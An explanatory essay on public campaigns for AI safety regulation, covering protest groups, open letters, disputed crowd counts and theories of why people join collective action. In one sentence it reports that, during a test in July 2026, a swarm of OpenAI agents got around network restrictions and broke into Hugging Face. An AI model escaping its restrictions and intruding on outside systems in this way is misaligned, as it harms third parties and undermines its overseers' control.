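# Public campaigns for AI safety regulation: why people join, what the campaigns are for, and how long they last

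## The campaigns, the organisations and the basic terms

Public campaigns for AI safety regulation are attempts by people outside government to get governments and companies to slow, restrict or pause the development of advanced artificial intelligence. They became widely visible in March 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause. By late 2026 campaigners were also marching, going on hunger strike, interrupting industry dinners, lobbying legislators and spending money on elections.

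Most of the campaigns concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Protesters most often gather outside three of the companies that build them: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Many of these protesters fear that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, a danger called extinction risk or existential risk. By advanced AI they usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have roughly human ability in every area, or superintelligence, which would surpass people at nearly everything. Other campaigners care more about present-day harms, which people already feel or can see nearby, such as job loss, harm to children, abusive images and local harm from data centres. The campaigns most often call for a pause, which would halt the training of more capable frontier models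 until stated conditions are met but leave existing AI systems in use.

### Forms of campaign and kinds of motive

Campaigners use four main methods. An open letter is a public statement that people sign. Lawful protest covers marches, rallies and pickets that stay within the law. Direct action is protest that disrupts its target, such as a blockade or an interrupted event, and it may break the law. In organised lobbying and election spending, campaigners approach legislators themselves or get voters to do so, and spend money to elect or defeat candidates. A hunger strike doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It obstructs nobody and is usually legal, but it puts far more pressure on its target than holding a placard does.

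Direct action need not involve violence. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Fortune (2026) that people easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that would eradicate technology by force. Fortune reported on the protest groups after an attack in April 2026 on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

People can take part in any of these forms for different reasons. Someone with an instrumental motive joins because they expect the action to help bring about a result, such as a law or a pause. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher, gave such a reason at a San Francisco march in July 2026. She doubted that demonstrations alone would change much, but thought they could lead people to contact their elected representatives, who might then act (Hindustan Times, *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI,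 Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle). If she came to believe that people weren't contacting their representatives, or that the representatives weren't acting, she would have less reason to march.

Someone with an expressive motive joins to express their values or their membership of a group, whatever the result. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a possible example from a London march in February 2026. One of a trio of picture-book authors and illustrators had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". That work adds very little to the chance of a new law, and makes more sense as a way of declaring what she stands for. She may have hoped for a law as well, since one person can easily have both motives and an observer can rarely tell from an act what motivated it.

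Expressive motives often go together with collective identity, which means both a person's sense of belonging to a group that shares a cause and the group's shared sense of who it is. But a person can sign a letter out of private conviction without feeling any tie to the other signatories.

### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement, 2023–2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works mainly through public statements and funding, published the letter of March 2023 about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they went on training larger models. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

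Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI has since become a network of national groups. It calls for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can prove that going further is safe and the technology is under democratic control, and it keeps to lawful protest. PauseAI US is a separate national organisation led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. It runs its own campaigns for a pause and also commits itself to nonviolence and following the law. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, citing Wired, reports that in May 2024 Elmore called the group's methods "actually very moderate" and PauseAI's leaders said they were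 not considering sit-ins or encampments at the time.

ControlAI also dates from 2023. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy, and it holds no demonstrations at all. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes an "inside game": ControlAI buys advertising, once including a blimp over the first international AI Safety Summit, and asks British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk. (Transformer is itself close to this world. It discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher, and that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of AI safety work.)

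PauseAI also timed protests to the international AI summits. Its members protested at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when governments met there for the first summit, and in thirteen countries in May 2024, before the next one in Seoul. For the February 2025 summit in France, they also protested in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the first time.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who UnHerd (2026) says met through PauseAI, founded a more confrontational group called Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use direct action, which PauseAI did not allow. Stop AI grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag, which is a fair summary of its aim. Its members profess nonviolence and practise civil disobedience, which means openly breaking the law as a form of protest. In February 2025 they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested three of them.

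That September, three people, including Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices, by Transformer's count. For *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, Waite (2025) interviewed activists taking part outside Google DeepMind in London. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, also fasted there.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second public statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence rather than the halt of six months or more it had sought in 2023. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bengio signed again, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI researcher, and Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin.

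### Marches and a surge of recruits, 2026

Pull the Plug brought a different kind of demand into the British campaign. Its founders want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would decide how AI should develop. Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set it up at the end of 2025. On its website the group describes itself as non-violent and calls for regulation and democratic oversight. Almost all the grievances it lists there are present-day harms, such as copyright theft, surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage. The group accepts direct action. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes members unfurling a banner and shouting during a technology dinner at a London hotel, where a senior executive of the chip maker Nvidia was on the programme.

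Pull the Plug and PauseAI jointly organised the London march of February 2026, which went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction risk. An academic who had won a class action against Apple spoke about corporate power and said little about AI, and many marchers brought up data centres and their use of water. The march ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups.

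In San Francisco, Trazzi had started Stop the AI Race, a group that organises marches and rallies. In March 2026 he led a march from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI, Musk's AI company. One of the speakers, writing in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, thought most of the crowd believed AI was quite likely to kill everyone. The group protested again on 11 July, this time at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Financial Express (2026), the group's website made a single demand, a conditional pause: the head of every major AI company should publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. Employees of AI companies also published an open letter in July 2026.

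The condition exists because a company that stops alone loses ground. Zac M. Davis, a former software engineer, argued at a San Francisco rally on 14 November that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. His point about China calls for action by governments, not just companies, and the group's demands have shifted the same way. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that organisers of the group's 17 September march wanted a global treaty as well as a pause, and urged the city to declare a local AI state of emergency. By the November rally, they wanted a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek report drawing on the news agency AFP, adds that the group had announced rallies in about 20 cities,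 timed for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping the following week.

By then, two pieces of news had brought the campaigns many new recruits. In July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents got around network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI reported several times its usual number of sign-ups. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, found its British branch outside Downing Street, the prime minister's office, in mid-September. The branch's director, Joseph Miller, told him that "suddenly the message clicks". Also in September, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative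 Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress.

PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's offices to Downing Street again on 21 November 2026, asking for tighter regulation and a halt to frontier AI development. Marchers interviewed by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, Yeni Şafak's source, talked mostly about extinction. One, a 33-year-old man, said he knew it sounded "incredibly science fiction". Another compared the global ban he wanted with the ban on the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. Pull the Plug has called its own march for 5 December, over a broader set of complaints.

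### How many people turn up

Nobody keeps an official tally of these protests, so the figures come from organisers, participants and reporters. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) gives the lower figure for the London march of November 2026. The higher one is from a Russian report, Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, which cites a correspondent of the state news agency TASS. Two local journalists estimated crowds in San Francisco. Hunter (2026) did so for the July march in *Photos*, and Torrez (2026) for the September one in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The last row of the table is a protest on another issue, a London march against public spending cuts, reported in Minval.az's *В Лондоне прошла акция протеста*.

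| Date | Protest | Size | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, PauseAI UK's first | 2 | Miller, one of the two, to Foot |
| Summer 2025 | London, PauseAI | a few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | 300 at the peak | Transformer, without naming the estimator |
| | | 500 over the day, assembly included | Pull the Plug |
| March 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
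| | | roughly 150 | a speaker at the march |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | about 400 | Financial Express, without naming the counter |
| | | over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, via Hindustan Times |
| | | hundreds | Hunter |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | dozens | Africanews |
| | | about two dozen | Torrez |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | about 150 | AFP, via Enikos |
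| 21 November 2026 | London, PauseAI UK | hundreds | A News |
| | | about 1,000 | TASS, via Подмосковье сегодня |
| June 2025 | London, against spending cuts | thousands | RIA Novosti, via Minval.az |

The two figures for February 2026 are compatible, since one is the crowd at its peak and the other includes everyone who came for any part of the day. However, the larger figure comes from a group that has an interest in a high count.

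The July figures are harder to reconcile. A crowd of 400 is technically "over 200", but a reporter who thought 400 people were in the street would hardly have described it that way. Nobody has explained where the 400 came from, so the evidence supports about as much as "a few hundred". For November, Yeni Şafak also reports "hundreds", but its wording is so close to that of A News that the two probably drew on the same agency report and should count as a single estimate against TASS's.

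By the highest count, the largest of these AI marches drew about a thousand people. The People's Assembly, an established coalition of left-wing activists, drew "thousands" to its march against spending cuts, with no exact count. Transformer called the February turnout tiny compared with some of the massive protests London had seen in recent years.

The crowds have grown in London but not in San Francisco. London's rose from two people to several hundred in three years, and Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown along "an exponential curve". San Francisco's fell from a few hundred in July to a few dozen at most in September, within weeks of Coxon's resignation and at the height of the rush to sign up. The September march was on a Thursday morning and the July one on a Saturday, which may explain much of the drop. But the November rally was also on a Saturday, and it drew no more people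 than the speaker's estimate for March.

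## Theories of why people join collective action

At most about a thousand people joined the London march of November 2026, in a city of nearly nine million. People who shared the marchers' fears had a sensible reason to stay at home, because if the campaign wins a law that makes AI safer, the law will protect them too. This is an example of the free-rider problem, in which each person has a reason to leave the work to others because everyone shares the benefit whether or not they helped to win it.

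The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group who think only of their own interest won't contribute, because one member's effort makes almost no difference to whether the group gets what it wants. He expected small groups to do better. He thought a large group could still succeed if it forced its members to pay or offered contributors something nobody else could have, such as the legal help a trade union gives only to its members.

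### The joining formula

Olson's argument is easier to examine as a comparison of benefits and costs. A person joins if

p × B + S > C

Here p is the chance that the campaign would succeed if this person took part and fail if they didn't. B is the benefit if the campaign succeeds, S is the satisfaction and social reward of taking part, and C is the cost. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook used a similar formula in 1968 to explain why people vote. Instrumental motives belong in p × B and expressive ones in S.

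Suppose that going to a march costs someone £40 in train fares and lost time, and that the campaign wants a law that would cut everyone's chance of dying because of AI by one percentage point. If the marcher values their own life at £2 million, the law is worth £20,000 to them (B). If their chance of deciding whether the law passes (p) is one in ten million, p × B is a fifth of a penny. These numbers are invented, but even if p were a hundred times higher, p × B would be only 20 pence. A self-interested person will march only if S is worth at least about £40 to them, perhaps because they like spending the day with the other marchers.

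For someone who cares about every other person as much as about themselves, B is a £20,000 gain for each of eight billion people, or £160 trillion. With the same p, p × B is £16 million, far more than the train fare. Even if they gave a stranger's life a thousandth of the weight of their own, p × B would still be about £16,000. So a person who believes that AI might kill everyone can have an instrumental reason to march even in a huge campaign, which Olson's self-interested member never has.

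However, this result depends heavily on p.

| Chance of being decisive (p) | p × B for the self-interested marcher | p × B for the marcher who counts everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | a fifth of a penny | £16 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | almost nothing | £160 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | almost nothing | £16 |

A marcher who counts the benefits to everyone breaks even when p, the chance that one more marcher changes the outcome, is one in four trillion. It's hard to see what evidence could show whether p is higher than that. The chance is easier to estimate for a vote, because a known rule turns votes into a result and past elections show how often a contest is close enough for a few votes to matter. No such rule links the size of a march to legislation. A government might ignore a hundred thousand people or respond to two hundred, and nobody can rerun a march with one person fewer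 to see what changes.

The value of p could even be negative, because a march can hurt its cause, for instance by making it look eccentric. The formula should therefore use the chance that one more marcher makes the campaign succeed, minus the chance that they make it fail. If the chance of making it fail is larger by one in ten million, the same £40 trip does £16 million of expected harm.

Counting the benefits to everyone also changes C, because C includes the good the marcher could have done with the afternoon. If writing to an MP had twice the chance of being decisive, marching would mean giving up £32 million of expected benefit to get £16 million. An enormous B is therefore a reason to do something about AI, but not necessarily to march.

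S causes a different problem, which is that no behaviour could count against the formula unless somebody measures S separately. If someone marches although p × B is tiny, a defender of the formula can always say that S must have been large, and if they stay at home, that it must have been small.

For a harm that hasn't happened yet, Olson's argument implies that self-interested people will be even harder to recruit. They have to discount the benefit of preventing the harm by the chance that it would never have happened, and many people care less about distant losses than about immediate ones. Extinction would also affect everybody, so the group that gains from preventing it is as large as possible. By contrast, each of the few hundred households near a proposed data centre has a lot to lose soon, and each objection makes up a noticeable share of the total. On Olson's account, their campaign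 should find members more easily, even if extinction would be far worse.

### Injustice, efficacy, identity and moral conviction

Psychologists have tried to measure people's motives directly, mostly with questionnaires. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, combined the results of 182 samples of people, including students, farmers, women, gay men and members of ethnic minorities. They looked at three possible predictors of protest:

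- Injustice, which researchers measured by asking whether people thought that others treated their group unfairly, or whether they felt angry about it.
- Efficacy, which they measured by asking, for example, whether people believed that together they could change the problem.
- Identity, which they measured by asking whether people saw themselves as members of the group and felt strong ties to it.

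The studies then compared the answers with a measure of collective action. Some recorded only whether people approved of a protest. Others recorded whether people said they would take part, or what they had actually done, such as signing a petition.

All three predictors had a moderate relationship with collective action. The average correlation was 0.35 for injustice, 0.34 for efficacy and 0.38 for identity, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that each predictor, taken alone, accounts for about 12 to 14% of the variation between people. The relationships were weaker for behaviour than for opinions about protest:

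| Predictor | Approval of protest | Intention to take part | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Efficacy | 0.70 (two samples only) | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Feelings of injustice, such as anger, predicted action better than the judgement that something was unfair (0.49 against 0.34). Identifying with a movement also predicted it better than identifying with the group the movement was for (0.43 against 0.34). For example, a woman's identification with the feminist movement should be a better predictor of whether she will protest than her identification with women in general.

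The efficacy result is hard to explain with Olson's theory. Many of these questions are about what the group can achieve together, which is different from p, the chance that one person is decisive. A self-interested person who thinks the group is strong has more reason to stay at home, because the group can win without them. Yet people with more faith in their group were, on average, more willing to join. One explanation is that people with a strong social identity think about what "we" can do, while Olson's member thinks about what "I" can do. In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach* contrasts the two views in this way, and adds that identity helps relatively powerless people to act as a group.

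Group identity is central to van Zomeren and colleagues' social identity model of collective action. They proposed that it leads people to act both directly and indirectly, by making them more likely to feel that the group is treated unjustly and to believe in the group's power (efficacy). They tested the model on 27 samples that had measured identity, injustice, efficacy and action together. The direct path from identity to action had a strength of 0.21. The path through injustice came to about 0.07 (0.26 × 0.28) and the path through efficacy to about 0.05 (0.19 × 0.28). On these figures, more than a third of the relationship between identity and action is indirect.

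The model fitted the data better than three rivals that van Zomeren and colleagues tested, but a good fit can't show which factors cause which. A model in which people first feel an injustice, and come to identify with the group because of it, would fit the same correlations equally well.

In *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage in collective action*, Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) updated the earlier work using 1,235 effects from 403 samples and more than 120,000 people. They added a fourth motive, moral conviction, a strong and absolute stance on a moral issue. Researchers usually measure it by asking how much someone's opinion reflects their core moral beliefs. According to *Cultural Logics of Honor, Face, and Dignity as Moderators of the Relationship*, the update confirmed all four motives across groups and cultures, with some differences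 between cultures.

In the larger collection of studies, correlations were also generally weaker with actual behaviour than with self-reports. The correlations with actual behaviour were 0.30 for identity, 0.25 for injustice and 0.24 for efficacy, compared with about 0.4 for each with self-reports. Moral conviction was the exception, at 0.36 for both, but only ten of its results concerned actual behaviour.

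Even the correlations with behaviour don't show that any of these motives causes people to protest. Someone may come to identify with a movement because they went on a march. A friend in the movement may both convince someone that protest works and bring them along. Someone who has just reported on a questionnaire that they are angry may say that they would march simply to be consistent.

Another problem is that many people don't act on their stated intentions. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked students in Hong Kong a week before a protest whether they would go. About 17% said they would or probably would, and 3% went. The gap may have been unusually large because a well-known bookseller who was due to lead the march pulled out that morning, fearing for his safety. However, van Zomeren and colleagues cite a study in which Dutch farmers' intentions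 predicted well whether they protested over the following two years.

Van Zomeren and colleagues tested whether the motives cause action, rather than the reverse, by comparing studies that had changed a motive experimentally or measured it before the action with the rest of their studies. The effect sizes were nearly the same for injustice (0.37 in the first group, 0.36 in the rest) and for efficacy (0.36 in both). The effect of identity was smaller in the first group (0.30 against 0.41), though the difference could have been chance. They concluded that the motives do cause action and that any effect in the other direction is small.

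The experiments are good evidence that the motives can have some effect, but the similarity in size between experimental effects and survey correlations proves less than it seems to. The size of an experimental effect depends on how strongly the experimenter changes the motive, so there is no reason to expect it to equal a survey correlation. A study that measures anger first and protest later can't rule out that something else, such as a friend's influence, caused both. Identity is also hard to change in a laboratory, and some experimenters only reminded people of a group they already belonged to.

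Evidence also suggests that people will protest without much hope of influencing the government. Ayanian and Tausch (2020) surveyed 852 protesters in Russia, Ukraine, Hong Kong and Turkey, where taking part could be dangerous. Political efficacy was not the main factor in their intentions to protest. This fits the view that S matters a great deal, although these people had already protested and may differ from those who never do.

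The social identity model's implications for a future harm depend on what kind of grievance the harm is. Van Zomeren and colleagues distinguished lasting disadvantages, such as discrimination, from grievances over a single issue, such as a new tax or the building of a plant nearby. Injustice and efficacy predicted action better for single issues (0.41 and 0.39) than for lasting disadvantages (0.28 and 0.25), while identity predicted it equally well for both. The difference for efficacy was less certain once they allowed for differences in research methods.

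A danger from future AI looks more like the planned plant than like discrimination. If so, anger and a belief that the campaign can win should both matter. But the campaign has to create its own group identity, because "people whom AI might kill" includes everyone, and nobody grows up identifying with that group. It also has no victims to be angry on behalf of. People could instead be angry at the companies for taking the risk without asking anyone. Moral conviction could also motivate them, since a person can think it wrong to risk other people's lives before anyone has been harmed. These are extrapolations, because the studies were mostly about groups that already had a grievance.

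### Recruitment through friends

People can be angry, hopeful and morally certain and still never go to a march because nobody they know is going. In 1980 the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared how religious and political movements had recruited their members, and found that most recruits had joined through someone they already knew. The main exception was Hare Krishna, which expected its members to give up most of their ties to outsiders. Its members had few outside friends left to recruit, so they approached strangers in public places. Snow and colleagues also thought that other commitments could keep a person from joining.

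Studying only people who joined can mislead, however. If most members had a friend in the movement, friends may be good at recruiting, or most people in those circles may have had such a friend, including many who never joined. A better study would start with people who all wanted to join and compare those who did with those who didn't.

In a 1986 paper, Doug McAdam used application forms from the 1964 Freedom Summer project to compare 720 people who went with 239 who had applied and then withdrew. The project brought students, most of them white and from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in the project's schools. As it began, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers.

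Those who went and those who didn't both strongly supported the project's aims. But those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and knew more people who were also going. Close friends mattered more than acquaintances.

In the formula, friends can change both S and C. Travelling together is cheaper and more pleasant, and backing out is harder when a close friend is still going. But McAdam couldn't assign friends at random. The most determined applicants may have made activist friends because they were determined, so the friendships may partly reflect commitment rather than cause it. *A More Comprehensive SIMCA* attempts to include such factors in the social identity model by adding two motives specific to activists, empowerment and embeddedness, to the four that apply to protesters in general.

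Freedom Summer was also far more demanding than a Saturday march. Volunteers needed a great deal of support from friends to commit to a summer in Mississippi, but a two-hour protest outside OpenAI's office may require very little. McAdam's results are probably a better guide to who joins a hunger strike or a blockade than to who joins a march.

If people join mainly through friends, it makes little difference whether the harm has happened yet. A campaign will grow where its members already live, work and study, and may miss people elsewhere who are just as frightened. News stories bring in people who have no friend to march with, so a surge in sign-ups should produce a smaller surge in marchers. The small San Francisco march during PauseAI's rush of sign-ups in September 2026 fits this, but it's weak evidence because a different group organised the march and held it on a working day.

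### Thresholds and the Hong Kong experiment

People also respond to how many others, including strangers, are taking part. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must take part before that person will.

Imagine six people deciding whether to go to a march. Ana will go even if nobody else does, so her threshold is 0. Ben will go if one other person does, Chloe if two do, Dev if three do, Ella if four do and Farid if five do. Ana goes, so Ben does too. Chloe then joins them, and so on until all six are marching.

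Now suppose that Ben has flu. Ana still goes, but Chloe needs two people and can see only one, so she stays at home, and then Dev, Ella and Farid do too. Ana marches alone, although nobody's opinions have changed. In Granovetter's own example, a hundred people had thresholds from 0 to 99, and raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 reduced a riot of a hundred people to one rioter.

A small march is therefore poor evidence that few people care. It may be small because nobody had one of the low thresholds needed early on. Such a gap is less likely in a larger group, where several people may have the same threshold. If a seventh person, Gita, also needed only one companion, she and Ana would be enough for Chloe, and the march would go ahead without Ben. The model is hard to test because researchers can rarely observe thresholds, and after the event they can usually find a set of thresholds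 that would explain the turnout.

Gaps are probably more likely when the harm is in the future. People who have already been harmed will often protest alone, which gives others someone to join. Without them, a campaign depends on a few people who are willing to go first because an argument convinced them. PauseAI UK's first protest had two people, and if either had stayed home, the other would have been in Ana's position.

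Granovetter's example assumes that people become more willing to join as the crowd grows. Many later models of protest assume the same, because a large protest may be safer, more enjoyable and more likely to succeed. Olson's argument implies the opposite, because people can more easily leave the job to others when turnout is high. Cantoni and colleagues tested which effect was stronger.

Researchers studied the march that Hong Kong's democracy movement held every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return to China. In June 2016 they asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and offered a small payment for correctly guessing how many of the other students surveyed planned to. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17%. All the students then guessed again how many would actually turn up. Two weeks after the march,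 the researchers asked the students whether they had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students from Hong Kong who completed all three surveys.

Cantoni and colleagues split the students by whether their first guess was too low or too high. Students who had guessed too low came to expect about 4.5 percentage points more turnout when they learned the true figure, and they became less likely to march. Among those in this group who weren't told the figure, 3.5% marched, and being told lowered this by 2.1 points. Students who had guessed too high came to expect about 9.5 points less turnout, and they became more likely to march. In this group, 0.9% of those who weren't told marched, and being told raised this by 6.4 points.

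These percentages describe very few people. Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched at all. Converted into numbers of students, the results are as follows:

| First guess | Marched without the news | Marched after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 | 8 of 585 |
| Too high | 1 of 113 | 18 of 248 |

The result for those who had guessed too low is only weakly significant. The other result is firmer, but it relies on a comparison group in which only one person marched. Three more marchers in that group would have cut the effect from 6.4 points to 3.7. The two results come from separate sets of people and go in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

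Cantoni and colleagues relied on students' own reports of whether they had marched. To test the students' honesty about politics, they asked some of them sensitive questions directly and asked others the same questions in a way that hid each person's answer. Support for Hong Kong's independence was about the same either way. Support for violence was 17 points higher when the answers were hidden, so the students did conceal some views, but apparently not peaceful opposition. They probably weren't saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear either, because telling people that something is popular usually makes them more likely to say they did it, and here it made them less likely.

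Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible explanations, each affecting a different part of the joining formula, but call the evidence for all three only suggestive. If a march needs a certain number of people to have an effect, p falls once enough others seem likely to come. C may rise with the size of the crowd, since the students thought the government was more likely to crack down on a larger protest. S may be higher in a small crowd, because turning up when few others do shows more commitment. Consistent with this, students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had expected had more politically extreme friends than other marchers did.

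The experiment doesn't contradict McAdam. Students probably already knew whether their close friends were going, so they learned from the news about everyone else's plans. The news had a larger effect on students who expected a close friend to march, apparently because those students were close to going themselves. A person can want their friends to come and still feel less needed when they hear that thousands of strangers will be there.

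Cantoni and colleagues expect the prospect of a large turnout to keep people at home mostly where a protest belongs to a long-running movement and the government protects the right to assemble. They expect the reverse in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail. AI marches in London and San Francisco fit the first description better. But 26,000 people joined the Hong Kong march they studied, and they accept that the effect could reverse at a different level of turnout. Someone who hears that only thirty people are coming to an AI protest may feel badly needed, or may decide it's hopeless. The lack of a deadline probably encourages people to stay at home, since someone who fears something years away can let others march this month and tell themselves they'll go to the next one.

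## Why researchers and AI employees sign open letters

Anyone can sign an open letter in a few minutes, without travelling or knowing any activists. That removes most of the obstacles that keep people away from marches, and it helps to explain why tens of thousands signed the pause letter of March 2023 while PauseAI UK's first protest, the same year, drew two people. The ease of signing doesn't explain the signatories' motives, and some of them didn't support the proposed pause.

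### What the pause letter's first signatories wanted

In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the first signatories why they had signed. They wrote up the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a university course paper that has not been peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 in conversation and the rest in writing.

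Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Most didn't accept the letter's apocalyptic scenario either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, had weighed it up and found that on average it matched his beliefs.

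The signatories did agree that companies were developing AI too fast. Some would have welcomed the pause itself because it would give people time to prepare. Others wanted to help developers who already had doubts. For example, a manager who wants to delay a release can point to a letter signed by respected researchers. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies this kind of cover and that they probably had slowed down a little, though he admitted that nobody could know.

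Many signatories wanted to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others hoped to alert the public. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

Judging by the interviews, these signatories had instrumental motives, but they hoped for attention or regulation, not the pause. This counts against the view of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who dismissed the letter as virtue signalling, which implies an expressive motive. Most of the signatories mentioned job losses, and several talked about misinformation, scams, or the power of a few companies. So people who cared mainly about present-day harms signed a letter from an organisation best known for its work on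 extinction risk.

The 37 interviewees chose to reply, so they can't be assumed to represent the roughly 30,000 people who signed. Academics usually have public email addresses and company engineers often don't, so the method favoured academics. Signatories with reservations may also have been keener to talk, since an interview let them distance themselves from the parts they disliked. If so, the study exaggerates the disagreement. It also has no comparison group. McAdam compared Freedom Summer volunteers with applicants who withdrew, but Struckman and Kupiec didn't interview researchers who had refused to sign. Those researchers may have worried about jobs and misinformation just as much.

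The timing is a bigger problem for the finding about the pause. Nearly all the dated interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, a month or more after the letter. By then no company had paused, critics had called the letter alarmist, and it had received a great deal of publicity. Someone who had hoped for a pause in March had good reason to remember being sceptical and wanting publicity all along. People also prefer to give reasons that make them look effective, so a signatory who mostly wanted to take a stand might not say so or even know it.

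### What a signature costs and what it tells others

In the joining formula, the cost of signing (C) is tiny for a professor with a secure job. It can be much larger for an AI company employee, who might anger their employer or break a confidentiality agreement. Geoffrey Hinton didn't sign the pause letter. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left Google. The Hill reported on a 2024 letter by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Six withheld their names.

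The risk of signing also helps readers judge whether signatories believe the letter. When signing is safe and brings some good publicity, people will sign whether or not they believe the text, but if they could lose their jobs, mostly those who believe it will sign. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* lists DeepMind engineers among the pause letter's signatories. They were asking their own employer to stop some of its work, so their names are better evidence of concern than the names of people with nothing at stake.

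A signature also affects whether other people sign. The Future of Life Institute had privately approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter. In Granovetter's model, this recruits the people with low thresholds before anyone else has to decide. A researcher who would be embarrassed to sign alone could see two hundred colleagues already on the list. Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that, despite his objections, the letter appealed to him partly because its main signatories gave it the potential for public impact.

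Some employees have written letters mainly to learn where their colleagues stand. In 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking for limits on military AI. They believed the US government was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. An employee who has privately decided to refuse certain work can't count on anyone else refusing. A public list of signatories gives them some idea of how many others might refuse, and each signatory knows that the others have seen the list too.

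People also sign letters they disagree with, partly because signing is a yes-or-no choice and they compare the letter with having no letter at all. Imagine a scale of AI policy from 0, meaning no limits, to 10, meaning a permanent ban on new frontier models. Policy is now at 1, and a letter demands 7. A professor whose ideal is 3 would rather stay at 1 than move to 7, because 1 is closer to what she wants. But if she expects the letter only to push politicians from 1 to 2, she has a reason to sign. Everyone whose ideal is above 1.5 gains from a move to 2, while only those above 4 would gain from a move to 7.

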